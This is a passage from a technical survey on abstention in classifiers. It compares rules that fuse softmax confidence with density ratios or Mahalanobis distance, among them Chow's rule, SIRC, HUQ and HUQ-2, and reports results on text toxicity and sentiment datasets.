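The first term contains the softmax uncertainty if the softmax probabilities are correct. The second contains the *density ratio* $\rho(x) = p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, which is high where shifted inputs are common relative to in-domain ones. The system always rejects inputs that never occur in-domain.

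Here are three inputs with $c_{\text{in}} = c_{\text{out}} = 0.2$, so that an in-domain error costs 0.6:

| Highest class probability | Density ratio | Cost from doubt about the label | Cost from possible shift | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | answer |
| 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.26 | reject |
| 0.95 | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 | reject |

The rule amounts to a softmax threshold that rises as inputs become less familiar. With these penalties, at a density ratio of 0.1 the system needs a class probability of at least 0.70 to answer, and at a ratio of 0.5 it needs at least 0.83. At a ratio above 1, it abstains no matter how confident it is.

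Each signal is enough by itself in one limiting case. If there is no penalty for answering shifted inputs ($c_{\text{out}} = 0$), the rule becomes *Chow's rule*, which rejects when $1-\max_c p(c\mid x) > c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$. With $c_{\text{in}} = 0.2$, it rejects every input whose highest class probability is below 0.75. If there is no penalty for in-domain errors ($c_{\text{in}} + c_{\text{out}} = 1$), the rule becomes density-based rejection, which uses only the density ratio and rejects when $\rho(x) > c_{\text{in}}/(1-c_{\text{in}})$.

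Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, independently derived the same kind of rule from three different objectives. One puts a price on each outcome. Another requires the system to accept at least a certain share of in-domain inputs and at most a certain share of shifted ones. The last replaces the limit on shifted inputs with a minimum proportion of in-domain inputs among those accepted. In every case the optimal score is softmax uncertainty plus a multiple of the density ratio,

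$$1-\max_c p(c\mid x) + \mu\,\rho(x),$$

and only the multiplier $\mu$ and the threshold differ. (When outcomes have prices, $\mu$ grows with the shifted share.) On synthetic data, they required the system to accept at least 70% of in-domain inputs and at most 20% of shifted ones. With $\mu$ free to vary, the error rate on accepted in-domain inputs was 13.3%. The best of three fixed scores reached 14.3%, and one of the three couldn't meet both requirements at any threshold.

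### How badly can a softmax threshold fail?

Suppose a classifier sorts customers' messages into nine topics, and a tenth topic appears after training. Softmax has to divide all of its probability among the original nine. One message has a 99% chance of belonging to the new topic and another has a 1% chance, and for both, the remaining probability is spread evenly over the nine old topics. A perfectly trained softmax gives each old topic a probability of one ninth for both messages, so no softmax threshold can reject one and answer the other.

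Narasimhan and colleagues turn this into a worst case for a system whose only job is to reject the new topic. If the softmax threshold is at most one ninth, the system accepts every message of this kind, and there is a population in which nearly all of them belong to the new topic. If the threshold is higher, the system rejects every such message, and there is a population in which nearly all of them belong to old topics. (The published proof swaps "accept" and "reject" in both cases, but the conclusion holds.)

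Softmax can also rank messages in the wrong order. If a message has a 90% chance of belonging to the new topic, a 9% chance of being about billing and a 1% chance of being about another known topic, softmax gives billing a probability of 0.9. A second message that is 60% likely to be about billing and 40% likely to be about delivery gets 0.6. The system is more confident in its label for the first message, but that label is wrong 91% of the time, compared with 40% for the second.

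This argument shows that softmax thresholds aren't guaranteed to work, but not that they usually fail. Real networks often become less confident on shifted inputs, which is why softmax entropy detected shifted photographs fairly well in the tests by Mukhoti and colleagues.

### Sums, products and SIRC

The optimal rule adds the two signals. Xia and Bouganis had earlier chosen to multiply them in SIRC (softmax information retaining combination). Written so that a high value means "reject", their score is

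$$U_{\text{SIRC}}(x) = \big(S_1^{\max} - S_1(x)\big)\,\big(1 + e^{-b\,(S_2(x) - a)}\big).$$

$S_1$ is a confidence score and $S_1^{\max}$ is its highest possible value. If $S_1$ is the highest class probability, the first factor is softmax uncertainty. $S_2$ is a familiarity score that tends to be lower for shifted inputs. Xia and Bouganis tried two versions of $S_2$, the sum of the absolute values in the embedding and a *residual* score based on how much of the embedding lies outside the main directions of the training embeddings.

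They set $a$ to three standard deviations below the in-domain mean of $S_2$, and $b$ to one over the standard deviation. This needs no shifted data. For an input whose familiarity is $z$ standard deviations above the mean, the second factor becomes $1 + e^{-(z+3)}$:

| Familiarity, in standard deviations from the in-domain mean | +1 | 0 | −1 | −3 | −5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor that multiplies softmax uncertainty | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 2.00 | 8.39 |

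Most in-domain inputs have familiarity near the mean, where the factor hardly changes. For two inputs within one standard deviation of the mean, SIRC can reverse the softmax order only if their softmax uncertainties differ by less than about 12%. SIRC therefore keeps nearly the same order as softmax among in-domain inputs, where softmax is good at finding errors. Familiarity has a large influence only when it is unusually low.

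Each way of combining the scores gives a boundary between accepted and rejected inputs, which can be drawn on a plot with confidence on the horizontal axis and familiarity on the vertical axis. For a weighted sum, the boundary is a straight sloping line. Xia and Bouganis object that this line can catch more shifted inputs only by giving up a lot of its ability to separate in-domain errors from correct predictions. For a plain product of confidence and familiarity, the boundary is a curve, which has the same problem among the more confident inputs. The product's ranking of inputs also depends on where the familiarity scale starts. An input with confidence 0.9 and familiarity 1 scores lower than one with confidence 0.6 and familiarity 2 (0.9 against 1.2), but adding 10 to every familiarity value reverses the order (9.9 against 7.2). SIRC's boundary is S-shaped. It is almost vertical at ordinary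 levels of familiarity, so only confidence matters there, and it bends towards higher confidence as familiarity falls.

On an image classifier with 200 classes, SIRC with the residual score raised the AUROC for separating shifted images from correct in-domain predictions from 0.910 to 0.926, averaged over nine shifted datasets. The AUROC for separating in-domain errors from correct predictions fell by less than 0.002. SIRC also performed well when the familiarity score was misleading. On frames from colonoscopy videos, the residual score alone had an AUROC of 0.38, worse than chance, but SIRC reached 0.955, compared with 0.958 for softmax.

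SIRC can't be optimal in general. An input with a softmax uncertainty of zero gets a SIRC score of zero, however unfamiliar it is. With a rejection threshold of 0.25, SIRC rejects an input with an uncertainty of 0.01 only if its familiarity score is more than six standard deviations below the mean. The optimal rule rejects such an input whenever the density ratio is high enough.

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scores separate, giving each its own threshold and accepting an input only if it passes both. The accepted region is a rectangle, so an input that is fairly doubtful on both scores can pass even though its two losses together exceed the loss from rejecting it. In their image tests, adding the second score clearly helped when the shifted images were very different from the training images, but helped little when they were similar. Their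 best-case metric picks both thresholds on the evaluation data and by design can't be worse for two scores than for one, so small gains on it are weak evidence that the second score helps.

### Where would the density ratio come from?

A *plug-in* estimator puts estimates into the optimal rule in place of the true quantities. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that its extra cost, compared with the optimal rule, is at most

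$$2\,\mathbb{E}\sum_c \big|p(c\mid x)-\hat p(c\mid x)\big| \;+\; 4\,\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{1}{1+\rho(x)}-\frac{1}{1+\hat\rho(x)}\right|,$$

where hats mark estimates and the averages run over an equal mix of in-domain and shifted inputs. Good estimates of both quantities therefore guarantee a nearly optimal rule. A classifier already provides $\hat p$, but $\hat\rho$ requires knowing where shifted inputs lie.

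MD is only a stand-in for the density ratio. Take the three comments from the two-dimensional example with a harmless and a toxic class, and suppose that shifted comments are spread evenly over an area of 1,000 square units around the two classes. With both costs at 0.2 again, the optimal rule gives:

| Comment | MD | Density ratio | Total cost of answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical harmless comment | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
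| Halfway between the classes | 1.5 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| Unlike either class | 4 | 74 | 14.8 |

The system correctly answers the typical comment and rejects the other two, but MD and the density ratio grow at very different rates. Between the typical comment and the halfway one, MD doubles while the ratio barely changes. From the typical comment to the unfamiliar one, MD rises less than sixfold and the ratio about 2,400-fold. When shifted inputs are spread evenly, the *logarithm* of the ratio grows roughly with squared MD, so MD must be squared and exponentiated to approximate the ratio used in the rule.

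This largely explains why Xia and Bouganis found sums disappointing even though a sum is provably optimal. When the shift is pronounced, the true density ratio is close to zero for most in-domain inputs, so adding it barely changes their order. Raw familiarity scores vary a lot among in-domain inputs, so adding them scrambles the softmax ranking. SIRC's exponential flattens that variation. Adding an exponentiated distance to softmax uncertainty would also flatten it, and could still reject an input on which the model is completely confident.

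The even spread was also a guess. If all shifted comments lay on the opposite side of the plane, the unfamiliar comment's density ratio would be near zero, but its MD would be the same. RMD makes a better-informed guess because it uses a background corpus to estimate where other texts lie. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that some guess of this kind is unavoidable, because no method that learns only from in-domain examples can get arbitrarily close to the optimal rule for every possible pair of in-domain and shifted distributions.

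Unlabelled inputs from the deployed system can replace the guess. If a share $s$ of them is shifted, their density is $p_{\text{mix}} = (1-s)\,p_{\text{in}} + s\,p_{\text{out}}$, and so

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{s}\left(\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} - (1-s)\right).$$

A second classifier, which learns to tell training inputs from deployment inputs, estimates $p_{\text{mix}}/p_{\text{in}}$. On inputs that are certain to be in-domain, this quantity equals $1-s$, which gives the shifted share $s$. But the formula magnifies errors when shift is rare. If a tenth of the inputs are shifted, an error of 0.1 in $p_{\text{mix}}/p_{\text{in}}$ becomes an error of 1 in the density ratio, enough to change the decision on the third input in the first table.

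Franc and colleagues tested such an estimate in their 2024 paper, using a classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and five shifted datasets. Their metric averages the error rate on accepted in-domain images and the share of shifted images that the system accepts, then takes the area under the curve, in percent. Lower is better. ASH and GradNorm are existing shift detectors that need no deployment data:

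| Score | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 17.5 | 13.6 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 11.1 |
| Sum, with estimated density ratio | 6.4 | 7.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| SIRC, with estimated density ratio | 14.3 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 9.8 |
| Sum, with ASH | 18.7 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 8.7 |
| SIRC, with GradNorm | 17.0 | 13.0 | 7.7 | 10.2 | 9.8 |

With an estimated density ratio, the sum does much better, but the estimate had a big advantage because the unlabelled data included images from the same shifted dataset as the test. With existing detectors, SIRC does better on SSB-hard and NINCO, the two datasets on which softmax also did worst.

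Narasimhan and colleagues tested both situations on a 100-class image problem and reported an area, where lower is again better. When the shifted training images came from a different source than the shifted test images, the versions of their rule that used no shifted training data often did better. On photographs of house numbers, for instance, the area was 0.204 without such data and 0.289 with it.

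They also tested the sum on ImageNet with the two familiarity scores that Xia and Bouganis used. With the residual score, the sum beat SIRC on five of eight shifted datasets. With the size of the embedding, the sum did worse than softmax alone on all eight, while SIRC stayed within about 0.01 of softmax. SIRC is therefore safer when nobody has checked the distance score, but the sum is better for an operator whose deployment data resemble the shift to come.

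### When shifted inputs have right answers

All of these results count every accepted shifted input as a failure. Xia and Bouganis describe question answering across domains as a different problem because the shifted questions still have valid answers. Shifted text often has a correct label too. For example, the toxicity classifier labeled most of the news comments correctly.

For such inputs, elementary probability gives a better starting point. Let $e_{\text{in}}(x)$ and $e_{\text{shift}}(x)$ be the chances of an error on $x$ if it comes from the training domain or from the shifted one. Then

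$$P(\text{error}\mid x) = P(\text{in-domain}\mid x)\,e_{\text{in}}(x) + P(\text{shifted}\mid x)\,e_{\text{shift}}(x), \qquad P(\text{shifted}\mid x) = \frac{s\,\rho(x)}{s\,\rho(x) + 1 - s}.$$

Ranking inputs by their probability of error gives the lowest selective risk at any coverage. For example, if half of all inputs are shifted and the system gets every shifted input wrong, an input with an in-domain error probability of 0.05 and a density ratio of 1 has a 0.525 probability of error. If the system gets only 4% of shifted inputs wrong, that probability falls to 0.045, and sending the input to a moderator would waste the moderator's time.

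Suppose that an error costs 1 and that rejecting any input, shifted or not, costs $d$. The system should then reject when $P(\text{error}\mid x) > d$, which rearranges to

$$e_{\text{in}}(x) + \frac{s}{1-s}\,\rho(x)\,\big(e_{\text{shift}}(x) - d\big) > d.$$

If the model is always wrong on shifted inputs, the ideal rule is the familiar sum with a positive weight on the density ratio. But if the error rate under shift is lower than $d$, the weight becomes negative, and a high density ratio is a reason to *answer*. A hybrid score with a fixed positive weight would then make the system's decisions worse. The operator can find out which case applies only by labelling some shifted inputs.

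The density ratio drops out under strict *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the chance of an error on any given input stays the same. Then $e_{\text{shift}}(x) = e_{\text{in}}(x)$, and a system that knows this chance should rank inputs by it alone. *Certify or Refuse* (2026) assumes covariate shift and estimates the selective risk after the shift by using the density ratio to reweight labelled in-domain examples. This reweighting works only where in-domain data exist.

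Reweighting is also sensitive to errors in the ratio. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), ratios from a classifier can grow without limit where in-domain data are scarce, so that a few examples dominate the average. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of in-domain and shifted inputs, the ratio jumps from 99 to 999 when its probability that an input is shifted rises from 0.99 to 0.999. A rejection rule that counts shifted inputs as failures is less sensitive to such errors because it will usually reject the input at either value.

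In practice, distance can still help under covariate shift, because a classifier only estimates its chance of error, and that estimate may be poor where training examples are sparse.

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) rank inputs by $p_{\text{correct}}(x)/p_{\text{wrong}}(x)$, the density of inputs that the classifier gets right over the density of those it gets wrong, rather than dividing them into in-domain and shifted. Ranking by this ratio reverses the order given by $P(\text{error}\mid x)$. Their version of MD computes one set of class centres and a covariance matrix from correctly classified training examples, and another set from misclassified ones. An input is suspect if it lies close to the misclassified examples and far from the correct ones. They also define a nearest-neighbour version, and add either score to one based on the logits. They report that their scores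 consistently beat existing ones in tests on images and text under covariate shift.

The weak point is finding enough suitable errors to fit the rule. A classifier that gets 99% of 10,000 training examples right leaves only 100 misclassified ones, far too few to estimate a covariance matrix in 768 dimensions. *Soft Dice Confidence* also cautions that an overfitted model's training data are typically unsuitable for fitting a rejection rule, so the rule then needs held-out examples. Errors on in-domain examples may also not resemble those caused by a shift.

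There is otherwise little evidence from text. Narasimhan and colleagues, Xia and Bouganis, and both papers by Franc and colleagues tested only image classifiers. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tests abstention on text by fine-tuning Llama-2 7B, an open language model, to sort texts into "negative", "positive" and a third class for shifted inputs, with synthetic examples of the third class. This classifier had the lowest area under the risk curve in the main comparison. But it is trained to reject shifted text, so the result is little evidence about shifted text that the system could have answered correctly.

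Any weighted sum of a distance and a confidence score needs a weight that accounts for their different units. Vazhentsev and colleagues avoid this problem for text classifiers by replacing each score with its rank.

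## How are distance and softmax confidence fused by rank in a text classifier?

Softmax uncertainty has almost no influence when added to squared Mahalanobis distance (MD), because its scale is much smaller. If a classifier's 768-dimensional embeddings follow the Gaussian model behind MD, ordinary comments have squared distances that average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. With two classes, softmax uncertainty can't exceed 0.5, so adding it can reverse the order of two comments only if their squared distances differ by less than 0.5, about an eightieth of a standard deviation.

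Standardising both scores (subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation) puts them in the same units but doesn't change the shapes of their distributions. A comment in a language absent from the classifier's training data might have a squared distance of 10,000, more than 200 standard deviations above the mean. If softmax uncertainty has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.08, it can never be more than about 6 standard deviations above its mean. The order of nearly all shifted comments would then depend on distance alone.

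Vazhentsev and colleagues (2023) instead use ranks, which come from a reference set $D$ of $N$ inputs sorted from least to most uncertain. The rank $R(u, D)$ is the position a score $u$ would have in that list. The distance and softmax ranks both run from 1 to $N$, so a weighted sum of them makes sense.

### What ranks keep and what they lose

Ranking preserves the order that each signal gives by itself, as Vazhentsev and Khamadeev point out in *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification improved classification accuracy for ambiguous texts*. But it discards the size of the gaps. Suppose a classifier gives 900 of 1,000 reference comments a softmax uncertainty below 0.01. An increase from 0.0001 to 0.009 could then move a comment up 800 places, although the classifier is almost certainly right at either value. The values from 0.01 to 0.5, which include most of the errors, share the remaining 100 places.

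Ranking also discards the size of the gaps between distances, spreading in-domain inputs evenly from 1 to $N$. With equal weights, moving from distance rank 300 to 500 penalizes a comment as much as moving up 200 ranks in softmax uncertainty, even if both distances are ordinary. A weighted sum of ranks therefore scrambles the softmax order among familiar inputs, the same fault that Xia and Bouganis found in sums of raw scores.

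### Switching between the signals

One way to protect the softmax order is not to add the signals at all. DDU, the density method that Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2021, switches between them:

1. Compute the density of training embeddings around the input.
2. If the density is below a threshold, label the input as shifted and ignore softmax.
3. Otherwise, compute the softmax entropy. Label the input as ambiguous if the entropy is high and as clear if it is low.

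The density threshold comes from a quantile of the training set, apparently chosen so that about 99% of training examples count as familiar. The pseudocode in the 2021 version reverses the comparison and would flag inputs with high density as shifted. Step 2 ignores softmax because its entropy is erratic on shifted inputs.

DDU distinguishes shifted inputs from ambiguous ones, which is useful when the two need different treatment. Mukhoti and colleagues tested this by choosing which handwritten digits to label next from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clean one. Labelling more ambiguous digits does little to improve a classifier. Choosing by density brought accuracy to 70% with 240 labelled images, while choosing by softmax entropy never got above about 50%.

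A moderation queue has to be ordered, but DDU doesn't specify whether an ambiguous comment should come before a shifted one. Vazhentsev and colleagues also object to ignoring softmax below the threshold. Many inputs there are borderline cases from regions of middling or low density, where the classifier's confidence is still informative.

### HUQ's three regions

Their own method, *hybrid uncertainty quantification* (HUQ), keeps a switch but uses a weighted sum for the less familiar inputs. It needs a distance threshold $\delta_{\min}$, a softmax threshold $\delta_{\max}$ and a fusion weight $w$, which the paper calls $\alpha$. Write $d(x)$ for the distance score, $u(x)$ for softmax uncertainty and $D_{\text{ID}}$ for the reference inputs whose distance is at most $\delta_{\min}$. The score is

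$$U_{\text{HUQ}}(x) = \begin{cases} R(u(x), D_{\text{ID}}) & \text{if } d(x) \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } u(x) \le \delta_{\max},\\ R(u(x), D) & \text{if } d(x) \le \delta_{\min} \text{ and } u(x) > \delta_{\max},\\ (1-w)\,R(d(x), D) + w\,R(u(x), D) & \text{if } d(x) > \delta_{\min}. \end{cases}$$

The top line covers familiar inputs with a clear label, which Vazhentsev and colleagues consider the most trustworthy. Ranking them only against other familiar inputs keeps their scores low, because $D_{\text{ID}}$ is smaller than $D$. The middle line covers familiar but ambiguous inputs, which they consider the most error-prone, and gives them their full softmax rank. All other inputs get the weighted sum.

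Here are five comments with 1,000 reference items, of which the 200 nearest count as familiar. The softmax threshold is at rank 900 and $w = 0.5$. We assume softmax ranks among the familiar items are spread evenly.

| Distance rank | Softmax rank | Region | HUQ score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 400 | familiar, clear | 80 |
| 150 | 950 | familiar, ambiguous | 950 |
| 250 | 400 | weighted sum | 325 |
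| 250 | 950 | weighted sum | 600 |
| 900 | 200 | weighted sum | 550 |

The comment with score 80 ranks 80th of the 200 familiar items. An implementation must keep these ranks as counts. Dividing each rank by the size of its set would turn 80 out of 200 into 0.4, the same as 400 out of 1,000, and familiar inputs would lose their protection.

### How many inputs get the weighted sum?

Vazhentsev and colleagues choose $w$, $\delta_{\min}$ and $\delta_{\max}$ by grid search, picking the combination with the lowest AURC on a held-out 20% of the training data. For $w$ they try 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The printed grid for $\delta_{\min}$ runs from 0% to 0.2%, and the one for $\delta_{\max}$ from 0.9% to 1.0%. If the percent signs were right, at most two training examples in a thousand would count as familiar.

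The appendix shows that these numbers are fractions, since its plots vary $\delta_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.30 and $\delta_{\max}$ from 0.80 to 1.00. It also lists a comment from Jigsaw, a toxicity dataset, that is farther from the training data than 16% of the test set. With $\delta_{\min}$ at 0.2, HUQ treats this comment as familiar and gives it exactly its softmax rank. A cutoff of 0.2% would make that very unlikely. So $\delta_{\min} = 0.2$ means the nearest 20% of training examples count as familiar, and $\delta_{\max} = 0.9$ means the 10% with the highest softmax uncertainty count as ambiguous if they are also familiar.

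Even so, the weighted sum handles most inputs. The appendix gives these settings for ELECTRA, a language model about as large as BERT, on five toxicity datasets, one of newsgroup topics and two of sentiment:

| Dataset | $\delta_{\min}$ | $\delta_{\max}$ | $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox (toxicity) | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.4 |
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| Jigsaw (toxicity) | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.3 |
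| Twitter (toxicity) | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.5 |
| ImplicitHate (toxicity) | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.7 |
| 20 News Groups (topics) | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| SST-5 (sentiment) | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| Amazon (sentiment) | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.9 |

Values such as 0.12 and 0.97 aren't on the printed grid, so the actual search must have been finer. At least 81% of training examples lie outside the familiar region on every dataset. On ParaDetox, SST-5 and Amazon, nearly all do, so HUQ reduces to a weighted sum of two ranks.

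DDU sets its distance threshold high enough to rely on softmax alone for about 99% of inputs like the training data. HUQ sets its threshold much lower and relies on softmax alone for less than 20% of them. HUQ's familiar region, where only softmax counts, therefore does little to prevent ordinary differences in distance from changing the order softmax gives these inputs.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that $w$ affects the results more than either threshold does. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses a version of HUQ that has no thresholds and takes the plain average of two percentile ranks. Whether such rank sums beat softmax or distance alone depends on the dataset.

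### HUQ-2 and the problem with averaging

HUQ has two weaknesses that better settings can't fully remove. One is that its score jumps at the thresholds. In the example with five comments, moving from distance rank 150 to 250 raises a clear comment's score from 80 to 325. The same move lowers an ambiguous comment's score from 950 to 600, so being less familiar makes that comment less likely to reach a moderator.

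Averaging the ranks can also hide one extreme signal. A comment could be farther from the training data than all 1,000 reference items while the classifier is as confident as it ever gets. Its ranks would be 1,000 and 1, and with equal weights its score would be 500.5. If the two ranks were independent, about half of ordinary comments would score higher, so the system would have to reject roughly half of its inputs before it rejected this one. The ideal rule rejects any input that never occurs in-domain, however confident the classifier is.

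HUQ-2, which Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues introduced in their 2025 study of medical texts, avoids both weaknesses with a single formula. Write $R_d$ and $R_u$ for the distance and softmax ranks. Up to a constant factor, which doesn't affect the order, the score is

$$U_{\text{HUQ-2}} = (1-w)\,R_d^2\left(1-\frac{R_u}{cN}\right) + w\,R_u^2\left(1-\frac{R_d}{cN}\right).$$

The formula uses no regions, so the score does not jump at thresholds. Squaring makes high ranks count for much more than middling ones. The factors in brackets reduce each signal's contribution when the other is also high, and the constant $c$ controls by how much.

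With $N = 1{,}000$, $w = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, a comment with distance rank 900 and softmax rank 200 gets

$$0.5 \times 900^2 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 200^2 \times 0.1 = 324{,}000 + 2{,}000 = 326{,}000.$$

A comment with rank 550 on both signals gets $550^2 \times 0.45$, or about 136,000. The two tie at 550 under a plain weighted sum, but HUQ-2 puts the comment with one extreme signal well ahead. Larger values of $c$ make a big difference for comments that are suspicious on both counts (HUQ-2 scores in thousands):

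| Distance rank, softmax rank | Plain sum | HUQ-2, $c=1$ | HUQ-2, $c=2$ | HUQ-2, $c=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900, 200 | 550 | 326 | 376 | 392 |
| 550, 550 | 550 | 136 | 219 | 247 |
| 900, 900 | 900 | 81 | 446 | 567 |
| 1,000, 1 | 500.5 | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 500 | 667 |

With $c = 1$, a comment that ranks last on both signals scores zero, so the system treats it as one of the safest to answer. The problem also occurs at less extreme ranks. A comment at rank 900 on both signals scores lower than one at rank 550 on both, and at distance rank 900, the score always falls as softmax uncertainty rises.

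Setting $c = 2$ removes the zero, but a comment that ranks last on both signals still scores only slightly higher than one that ranks last on distance and first on softmax. With $c = 3$ the order is more sensible. The very unfamiliar but confident comment still gets a high score, and only about 7% of ordinary comments would score higher if their two ranks were independent. The score still has a small fault, because at distance rank 1,000 it falls from 500,000 to 479,000 as the softmax rank rises from 1 to 250, and only then starts to increase.

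Squaring the ranks would be enough to score one extreme signal above two moderate ones. As $c$ grows, HUQ-2 approaches a weighted sum of squared ranks, which is 425,000 for ranks (900, 200) and 302,500 for (550, 550). This sum never falls when uncertainty rises, so a large $c$ is safer for an operator who can't tune it.

Favouring one extreme signal isn't always right, though. Vazhentsev and colleagues' 2023 appendix lists four ParaDetox comments on which MD and softmax uncertainty disagree, all of which the classifier labelled correctly. Two are short toxic comments with a disguised swear word. Their softmax uncertainty is higher than that of 90% of the test set, but their distance is higher than that of only about 15%. HUQ's average places both slightly below the middle of the test set. With $w = 0.5$ and $c = 1$, HUQ-2 would score them at about 340,000, well above a comment with two middling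 ranks, and send them to a moderator sooner. Averaging can therefore help when one signal is misleadingly high, but four hand-picked comments are too few to show which behaviour is better overall.

### Ranking a single new comment

A researcher can rank all test inputs against one another, but a deployed classifier often has to decide about each comment as it arrives, so it needs a stored reference set to rank the comment against. The system keeps one sorted list of the set's distances and another of its softmax uncertainties, then looks up where the new comment's scores would fall. For HUQ, it also keeps a separate list of softmax uncertainties for the familiar items.

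Ranking comments against a stored set can give a different order from ranking them within a test batch. Suppose half of a 1,000-comment batch is shifted, and every shifted comment has a larger distance than every in-domain comment. Within the batch, a typical in-domain comment ranks about 250th by distance, and the shifted comments rank from 501st to 1,000th. Against a stored set of 1,000 in-domain comments, the typical in-domain comment ranks about 500th, and every shifted comment may be at or beyond the last place. Results from ranking within a test set therefore may not carry over to deployment, especially if the test set mixes domains.

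The stored items should be held-out examples, not the ones used to fit the model and the distance score. A network is usually more confident on its own training examples. Their MD is also lower than that of new inputs, because the centres and covariance are computed from those same examples. With 9,000 training examples in 768 dimensions, if the embeddings are Gaussian, the mean squared MD is 768 for the training examples but about 840 for new in-domain ones. A typical new comment would then rank as more distant than about 97% of the training set. Real embeddings aren't Gaussian, so this gap will vary, but held-out examples avoid it.

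Ranks also saturate, so a comment twice as far away as the most distant reference item gets the same rank as one a hundred times as far away. Among comments beyond that distance, only softmax confidence determines the order. Adding more in-domain examples to the reference set may extend its range a little, but the ranks still can't distinguish degrees of shift that never occur in-domain.

*Multidimensional Uncertainty Quantification via Optimal Transport* (Kotelevskii, Fishkov and colleagues, 2025) has a worse version of this problem because it ranks several scores jointly. Its method, VecUQ-OT, represents each in-domain reference input as a point with one coordinate per score. It then matches these points to a fixed grid by minimizing the total squared distance, with some smoothing. A new input's position is a weighted average of grid points, and its uncertainty is that position's distance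 from the origin. The average can't lie outside the grid, and the weights become nearly equal for an input far beyond the reference data. Such an input lands near the middle of the grid and can look only moderately uncertain. To counter this, the method adds artificial points at up to five times the highest reference value of each score, which pull extreme inputs toward the outer edge of the grid.

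VecUQ-OT needs no labels because it treats all scores symmetrically. HUQ needs labelled examples to tune $w$, specifically examples that the classifier gets wrong. For ParaDetox, 20% of the sampled training data is about 1,600 comments, on which a classifier with 97% accuracy makes roughly 45 mistakes. Even the printed grid has 165 combinations of settings, so chance can easily affect which one is selected. On ImplicitHate, for example, the search selected $w = 0.7$ for one trained ELECTRA model and $w = 1$ for another, and at $w = 1$ the weighted sum ignores distance.

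The validation comments also come from the same source as the training data, so tuning on them can set the weight of distance for in-domain errors, but not for a kind of shift they don't contain. An operator who expects shifted comments needs some labelled ones in the validation set.

Distance can also set the weight itself, as in Hybrid Back-Off, a method in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026). The method combines the model's own output probability with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to predict errors from hidden-layer values. It ranks the new input's MD among the $N$ training distances and its own, then divides the rank by $N+1$ to get $r$. If $r$ is at most 0.5, the output probability gets a weight of $r + 0.5$ and the probe gets the rest. For example, $r = 0.2$ gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3. If $r$ is above 0.5, the method ignores the probe. The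 rule needs no search for $w$, but it ignores the probe long before an input is unusual, since even the more distant half of the training data has $r$ above 0.5.

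## Does rank fusion beat its components in text classification?

Fusing the two signals clearly helped on 20 News Groups, a dataset of forum posts sorted into 20 topics. With ELECTRA as the classifier, Vazhentsev and colleagues got a summed area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) of 433 for softmax uncertainty, 436 for Mahalanobis distance (MD), and 383 for HUQ, which combines the two by rank. Dividing by the roughly 7,500 test posts gives an average selective risk of 5.8% for softmax and 5.1% for HUQ. On Amazon reviews, HUQ did not improve on softmax alone (3,551 versus 3,529).

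These are two of the eight datasets in their 2023 paper, which chose tasks whose labels are often ambiguous. For Twitter they even built the test set from tweets on which annotators disagreed strongly. They trained ELECTRA and BERT five times each on every dataset, changing only the random seed. The table gives the mean summed area and its standard deviation over the five ELECTRA networks, where lower is better. The last two columns compare the hybrid with whichever of its two components did better:

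| Dataset | Softmax | MD | Hybrid | Change, ELECTRA | Change, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaDetox | 27.2 ± 5.0 | 11.8 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 2.3 | −4.7% | −6.5% |
| ToxiGen | 71.0 ± 6.1 | 66.2 ± 7.0 | 63.7 ± 5.5 | −3.8% | −0.2% |
| Jigsaw | 112 ± 17 | 101 ± 19 | 95 ± 11 | −5.9% | −3.2% |
| Twitter | 887 ± 17 | 913 ± 28 | 878 ± 16 | −1.0% | 0.0% |
| ImplicitHate | 380 ± 20 | 386 ± 53 | 386 ± 31 | +1.5% | −2.4% |
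| 20 News Groups | 433 ± 33 | 436 ± 32 | 383 ± 34 | −11.6% | −6.3% |
| SST-5 | 446 ± 5 | 459 ± 12 | 434 ± 5 | −2.8% | +0.9% |
| Amazon | 3,529 ± 62 | 4,693 ± 249 | 3,551 ± 57 | +0.6% | 0.0% |

(The paper gives slightly larger percentages, such as 13.0% for 20 News Groups with ELECTRA, because it divides by the hybrid's area.)

The hybrid has the lowest mean on six of the eight datasets for each network, though on Twitter with BERT the margin is only 0.4 out of 897. The gains tend to be larger when the two components are about equally good. On 20 News Groups they are almost tied, and combining them helps a lot, which suggests that they make different mistakes. On Amazon, MD is a third worse than softmax and adds little. ImplicitHate is an exception, because the components are close there too but ELECTRA gained nothing from combining them. Vazhentsev and colleagues suspect that differences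 between the training and test data explain such cases.

### Are the gains larger than the seed noise?

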